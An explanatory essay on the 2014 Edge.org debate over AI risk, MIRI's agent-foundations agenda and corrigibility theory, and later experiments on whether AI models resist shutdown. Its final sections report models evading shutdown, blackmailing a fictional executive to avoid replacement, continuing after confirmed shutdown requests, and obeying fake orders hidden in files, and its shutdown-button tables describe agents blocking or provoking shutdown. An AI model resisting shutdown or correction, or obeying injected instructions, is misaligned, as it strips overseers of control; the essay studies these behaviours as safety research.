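Hawking made the year's last big headline on 2 December, when the BBC interviewed him about an upgrade to the software that helped him speak. The software used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. He was pleased with it, but warned that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", because people evolve slowly and could not compete with a machine that redesigned itself. John Brockman, who runs the discussion site Edge.org, quoted the sentence in his question for 2015, and nearly 200 public intellectuals sent in essays, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

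### How soon?

Rodney Brooks gave the most confident reply. He had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was now running another robot company. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Brooks (2014) wrote that the people raising the alarm were "in tech but not AI", which was true of Musk but not of Russell. He thought it was a mistake to worry about people developing malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

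Brooks, who builds robots, argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could separate pictures with cats from pictures without, but did not give a machine any understanding of what a cat is, or any goals. The Roomba was perhaps the most independent robot, yet it could not tell a person from a chair leg and had no concept of a house. Faster computers alone would not fix this. People had been building aeroplanes for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that took a great deal of mathematics as well as computing power. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, researchers might build a machine with the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

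Other researchers expected human-level AI much sooner. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Each person gave the years by which they thought this 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, assuming science continued without major disruption. The last column of the table shows the average probability they gave to an existential catastrophe if such a machine existed.

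| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |

The years are medians. The top row matters most because the people in that group had little reason to favour Bostrom's views, but 71 of the hundred did not answer. Researchers who thought the question silly were probably less likely to reply, so the true medians for the field may have been later. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with "a few hundred years", and people who mostly expected a good outcome still gave catastrophe an 8 per cent chance, which is high.

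MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* rejected Brooks's assumption that anyone worried about AI must think human-level AI was close. Its author and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than the most-cited researchers did, and did not think it likely within "the next decade or two". They wanted more safety work straight away because it might take several decades. In its longer reply to Brooks, MIRI added that learning AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away.

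Brooks's own argument was also inconsistent. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found that experts had done no better than amateurs, and that predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, then told his readers to relax. Sotala objected in a comment that if nobody knew, nobody should be confident that human-level AI was far off either. Russell made the same point with a story from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

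Twelve years on, "a few hundred years" looks like the worst forecast in the exchange. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, a harder test than performing most professions. The forecasters described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI characterises that group as, roughly, junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so their date should not stand for the field's. But more cautious panels have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both experts and people with strong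 forecasting records did so on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Nobody had built the machine described in Müller and Bostrom's survey by 2024, but this is little evidence against the forecast, since respondents gave that date only a 10 per cent chance. MIRI's "decade or two" runs until 2034. If the forecasters who say 2030 are right, MIRI was also wrong, because it was too relaxed about the timing.

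Brooks's scepticism has held up better for robots than for software. Deep learning produced systems that write, reason and carry out long tasks, without first passing through a lizard stage. The Decoder (2026), summarising Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that the best score on one standard programming test rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year, although a leading model could read a clock with hands only about half the time. Robots are further behind, and in November 2026 the AI100 study, a long-running Stanford review of the field, still listed AI with a physical body among the open grand challenges. The dangers described in the April article, such as outwitting markets and manipulating leaders, do not require the dexterous hands that Brooks thought a dangerous machine would need.

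### Why would a machine want to harm anyone?

In a debate that Edge.org ran that November, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that prophets of doom "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Evolution had given some male primates a taste for domination, he argued, but nobody had to build that into a computer. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he added, and he wondered why nobody imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate innocents.

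The philosopher John Searle had gone further in The New York Review of Books of 9 October. He argued that real malice requires consciousness, which computers do not have. On this view Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not aware of playing. A superintelligent computer would likewise have no motives, so it could not set out to destroy anyone.

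Pinker and Searle replied well to Musk's talk of a demon, but they barely addressed Bostrom's argument. Pinker's remark that intelligence and goals are separate is Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious. MIRI answered Searle with the example of a person who is a piece on a giant chessboard, about to be crushed by a robotic knight that Deep Blue is moving. That person would need to know how good Deep Blue is at winning more urgently than whether it is really playing chess.

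MIRI also had an actual case of software doing harm without motives in Searle's sense. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

Russell joined the Edge.org debate late with a short reply called *Of Myths and Moonshine*. The worry, he wrote, was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision is one that scores well on an objective, which people have to specify and may well get wrong. Like Bostrom, he expected a capable system to protect itself and gather resources whatever its task. His central mathematical point was that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values.

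A small example shows why. Suppose a system has 10 units of some resource to divide between its task, which gets $x$, and something else that people value, which gets $y$, so that $x + y = 10$. If the objective counts only the task, the system maximises

$$U = x$$

and the best choice is $x = 10$, $y = 0$. Nothing in the objective is hostile to $y$. Each unit left there is simply one unit fewer for the task. Now let the designers count both:

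$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$$

Because of the square roots, each additional unit of either good adds less to $U$ than the last, so the system does best when one more unit of either would add the same amount. That happens at $x = 5$, $y = 5$, where $U$ is about 4.47, compared with 3.16 if everything goes to the task.

Including $y$ is not quite enough, either. If the designers give it a tenth of its proper weight, as $\sqrt{x} + 0.1\sqrt{y}$, the best choice leaves it about 0.1 of the 10 units. A less skilful system might do less damage, because if it converted only 6 of the 10 units to its task, it would leave 4 by accident.

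The optimisation example answers Pinker and Searle, since $y$ goes to zero without anybody wanting it to, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. The designers could notice that $y$ had vanished and correct the objective, which is how engineers deal with most mistakes. The argument becomes frightening only if the first bad result cannot be undone, or if the system conceals what it is doing until the harm cannot be undone. Russell thought a highly capable system with internet access could do irreversible harm, but he was relying on steps in Bostrom's argument that the example leaves out.

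### Was it all a distraction?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, had started the Edge.org debate with his talk *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). He thought that describing AI as a new kind of creature was already doing harm because it hid the people behind the machine. He did not mainly argue that the danger was distant.

Lanier's main example was translation. For decades researchers had tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using dictionaries and grammar. In the 1990s a group at IBM and others succeeded by matching new sentences, phrase by phrase, against a huge stock of human translations. Language changes daily, so the companies have to keep collecting fresh examples from millions of translators, without their knowledge or any payment. Lanier said these translators were still needed, unlike the makers of buggy whips, the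 usual example of an industry not worth preserving when technology displaces its workers. He compared talk of helping "the AI" to telling labourers that they were building the pyramids for a god, when they were building them for an elite.

This part has held up very well. Developers went on to train language models on the work of millions of writers, mostly without asking or paying them, and authors and newspapers have sued several AI companies over it. But this point is not evidence against Bostrom's argument, because a company could underpay its translators and also build something it cannot control.

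Lanier also addressed the danger itself, arguing that the trouble lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He gave the example of a cheap assassination drone that anyone could print at home. Swarms of these drones would be just as deadly whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program sent them out. He concluded that society should concentrate on controlling the actuator, and that the AI would be "of little importance".

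Lanier is right about the drones, and restricting dangerous equipment is sensible whoever might use it. But the AI in his example is no cleverer than the teenagers. If the authorities confiscated the drones, the teenagers could do little more, while a system of the kind the April article described might persuade someone to build more drones, or find a method that nobody had thought to restrict. MIRI compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. Lanier himself said that no algorithm was yet good enough to run the drones, so he was judging the AI of 2014, whereas the warnings concerned what might come later.

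The warnings probably did not distract people from nearer problems either. The April article listed autonomous weapons first among the risks, then turned to jobs. In the week of Lanier's talk, the New York Times ran a front-page story on bombs that choose their own targets.

### What to do about it

Musk and Russell agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Musk wanted governments to oversee AI. Russell wrote a few weeks later that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought infeasible and misdirected given how much good AI could do. He wanted researchers to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence, and to treat this as part of ordinary AI work, as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. The two positions are compatible if Musk had only finished products in mind, but he did not say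 what he wanted regulators to oversee. Russell had moved much closer to Musk's position by March 2023, when both men signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people around the world had become both more anxious and more optimistic about AI. In 2025, 59 per cent expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI products, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Americans are less optimistic, and in repeated polls more of them have said they are concerned about AI than excited by it.

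## MIRI's technical research agenda

Russell wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence aligned with human values, but his reply on Edge.org did not say what they should work on first. MIRI gave its own answer on 23 December 2014 in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a paper by its researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014). The paper divided the problem into three challenges. The first was to work out how to build an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, that would reliably pursue the goals people gave it. The second was to specify goals that were good for people. The third was to ensure that the agent cooperated while its programmers corrected mistakes, which the first version was bound to contain.

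MIRI called a system that reliably pursued beneficial goals "aligned", and the term gradually replaced "friendly AI", even among people who had no interest in the rest of the agenda.

### Theory before practice

Soares and Fallenstein thought testing alone could not justify enough confidence in a superintelligence. Its designers would also need to know exactly what problem it was supposed to solve and why its design would solve it. Researchers could start studying the problem immediately, before there was a design to study.

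Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations for general intelligence like those Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe concluded that no mechanism could play chess. He knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machines, but in those each step follows necessarily from the last, and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then working backwards to the best move. No computer can search every possible game, but after Shannon, programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

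MIRI's researchers also cited a cautionary example from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a circuit that used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution.

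The radio shows that a search can surprise the people who set it up, but it doesn't show that a theory would have helped them predict the result. The chess example is better, but chess has fixed rules and nobody disputes what counts as winning. General intelligence may have no ideal solution for practical systems to approximate, and some of the agenda's first readers thought no such solution existed.

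### Four questions about reasoning

Four of the agenda's six topics concern how an ideal agent would reason.

**Realistic world models.** In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives a stream of ones and zeros, considers every computer program that might be producing it, gives simpler programs more weight, and predicts what comes next. This predictor is not part of the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the ideal would be for an agent that, like any real AI, runs on hardware inside its world.

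They also asked how such an agent could keep its goal as its model of the world changed. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the programmers have defined diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent later models the world using quantum physics, it has to work out what counts as diamond in the new model. Rewarding the agent for what it observes would avoid this difficulty, but the highest-scoring agents would probably be those that seized control of their own sensors.

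**Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took actions it will not in fact take. This is difficult when other agents can predict its choice. An example is a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

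If the program treats the copy's move as fixed, it should defect, because defecting gets it 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. The copy does the same, so both get 1. If the program instead takes into account that the two moves must match, it compares only 2 each with 1 each, so it cooperates and gets 2.

Soares and Fallenstein asked what should happen if the other program does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time. One simple answer treats the program's own choice as evidence about the other's. If $p$ is the probability that the moves match, the expected payoffs are

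$$\text{cooperate: } 2p \qquad \text{defect: } p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$$

Cooperation is better whenever $p$ is above 0.75. When $p$ is 0.98, cooperating yields 1.96 and defecting yields 1.04. But an agent that always treated its choices as evidence would make strange decisions elsewhere, as the shutdown problem below shows, so this isn't a general solution, and nobody had one in 2014.

**Logical uncertainty.** Suppose a ball dropped into a box passes through a very complicated machine and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out, since that follows logically from the design. A real reasoner could have the complete blueprints and still not know. The agenda's question is what probabilities such a reasoner should give to statements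 it has not had time to work out.

An AI that improves itself, or builds a better AI, has to judge a system more intelligent than itself. It cannot check the successor's every action in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

One might hope that the AI could prove its successor safe. Suppose that both act only on what they can prove in the same formal system, $T$. To approve the successor, the first AI has to trust that whatever $T$ proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Martin Löb later sharpened the result. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", Löb's theorem is

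$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

So if $T$ could show, for every statement, that the statement is true if $T$ proves it, $T$ would prove every statement, including the false ones. The AI could safely trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI had partial solutions by 2014, but none were satisfactory.

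### The shutdown button

The fifth topic is error tolerance. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), presented at a workshop in Texas that January, calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent would let them alter it or switch it off, would not deceive or manipulate them, would repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and would build only successors that behaved the same way.

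"Corrigibility" examines the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when somebody presses the button, but it should neither prevent people from pressing it nor cause them to. It should otherwise carry on with its normal work, and any machines or programs it builds should also obey the button.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of value if it runs and 0 if somebody presses the button to stop it, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. For 1 unit of effort, the agent can block the button or trick somebody into pressing it. The table gives its expected value under three rules for what it receives when stopped.

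| Received if stopped | Leave the button alone | Block it | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 99 | 0 |
| A flat 150 | 105 | 99 | 150 |
| What it would have earned by running | 100 | 99 | 99 |

If the agent gets no compensation for the utility it loses by being shut down, it blocks the shutdown button, and if it gets too much, it tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only when the compensation exactly matches the loss, an idea that came from Stuart Armstrong at FHI.

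But then the agent has no reason to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the button would take 1 unit of effort. Whether or not anybody presses the button, the agent gets 99 if it does the extra work and 100 if it doesn't. The programmers could add an enormous penalty for machines that keep running after a shutdown, but the compensation would grow to cancel it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent prefers to skip the work, however small the saving and however bad the effect on shutdown.

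Compensation can also give the agent a reason to have the button pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the gamble is worth 5 on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would earn 10 whenever it kept running, and its compensation for a press would also be 10. It therefore builds the arm. An agent makes this kind of mistake if it treats its choices as evidence, and Soares and colleagues hoped that a better decision theory would remove it. They thought the construction machinery was the harder problem.

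The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines its six assumptions. One is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the theorem would not apply to an agent that disliked tampering in itself. Soares and colleagues had already rejected the obvious way to create that dislike, a penalty for tampering, because the agent would search for methods that the definition of tampering did not cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Their objection seems right for a penalty added to a goal that conflicts with it, but less clearly right for a system whose makers manage to train it to value correction in the first place.

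### Learning what people value

The sixth topic is value learning, because a reliable and correctable agent still needs a worthwhile goal. Soares and Fallenstein, like Bostrom, doubted that anyone could write out in full what people want, so the system would have to learn it.

The system has to be built to act on what its makers meant, as well as to understand it. People who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraception, and a system could likewise understand its makers' intentions without acting on them.

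A system that learns values from examples may learn the wrong ones. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the system might fill the world with smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that detects when its examples leave a question open and asks its operators. It would also need to judge which questions matter, since people care whether the smiling figures are human but usually don't care whether there is a breeze.

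### Why these topics, and the objections

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a later version of the same paper, gives four tests for choosing a research topic. Researchers should be able to make progress on it immediately. It should be a topic that few people are already working on, which ruled out program verification despite its importance. It should help with alignment in particular, rather than only with building intelligent systems. Finally, it should be work that people cannot safely leave to an AI. A capable AI could improve computer vision for its makers, but it would be unsafe to rely on a system that has reasons to deceive them to work out how to prevent deception.

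One early reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed without advanced machines to study, and thought that safety and capability would have to develop together. Another pointed out that the human brain, the only known general intelligence, looks like a large collection of rules of thumb and not an approximation to some ideal. Soares answered with the chess example. He said that a computer would have helped Shannon, but that Shannon's theory was a great advance without one, and that it would be imprudent to neglect safety until advanced machines arrived.

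Others said that work on decision theory and logical uncertainty was general AI theory, not safety research. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress in these areas could help people build any kind of intelligent system, but argued that it would help far more with aligned ones. They wrote that developers might reach superintelligence with methods that "work for reasons we don't quite understand", and that people would probably be unable to align the result. That fairly describes how developers later built large language models, but it also weakens the case for the agenda. If the most capable systems do not use an explicit decision theory, a better decision theory may not help control them.

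### An outside review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund FLI's first grants, reviewed MIRI's research before deciding whether to support it. MIRI submitted five recent results. The foundation's reviewers included four technical advisers, among them Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. The foundation also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff members spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

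Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

There are reasons to discount the review a little. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, though such a prediction would be convenient for any research group. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, so the review covered only part of the agenda. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, was also the most favourable.

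Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but still gave it $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. A year later, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

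### From research to advocacy

According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the institute renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on aligning systems built with machine learning.

The best-known result of the original programme came that September, when Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method that treats probabilities as market prices. A ticket pays 1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, and the method sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, the price of a ticket on the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 will settle at about a tenth long before anyone calculates the digit. This is a good answer to the puzzle of the machine in the box. Like Shannon's full game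 tree, the method is far too slow to use, and no major AI developer is known to have built a system on it.

MIRI shifted most of its effort to more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and in 2024 it announced that policy and communications were now its top focus. The Agent Foundations team left that June. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing quickly. A staff member who commented on the June newsletter still thought the research was worth having, but said the leadership no longer had enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Open Philanthropy's advisers had made much the same point about timing eight years earlier.

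The research continues elsewhere. Garrabrant and several former colleagues have joined Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. An employee who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser called the old team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is probably true of discussions within AI safety, but Soares and Fallenstein had hoped for much more in 2014.

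### Do AI models resist shutdown?

Researchers can now test a version of the shutdown problem on real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and partway through told them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

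Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, looked at the same test for Google DeepMind. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths, which it treated as its main task. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, both Gemini and o3 stopped resisting. They concluded that the test gave no compelling evidence of a survival drive. A critic replied that instrumental convergence had never depended on such a drive, and the agent in the table above blocks its button without one. The two sides still disagreed about whether clear instructions would keep working as models became more capable.

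In another experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as only weakly positive, partly because that scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal.

The broadest test so far uses more ordinary situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming and other computer work, and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of 63,000 trials, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often saying that they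 had work to finish.

When there was no way to check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. Some of this caution was sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files the models had to read, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. None of these experiments tested the harder requirement in *Corrigibility*, that an agent should make sure the shutdown button keeps working in whatever it builds.
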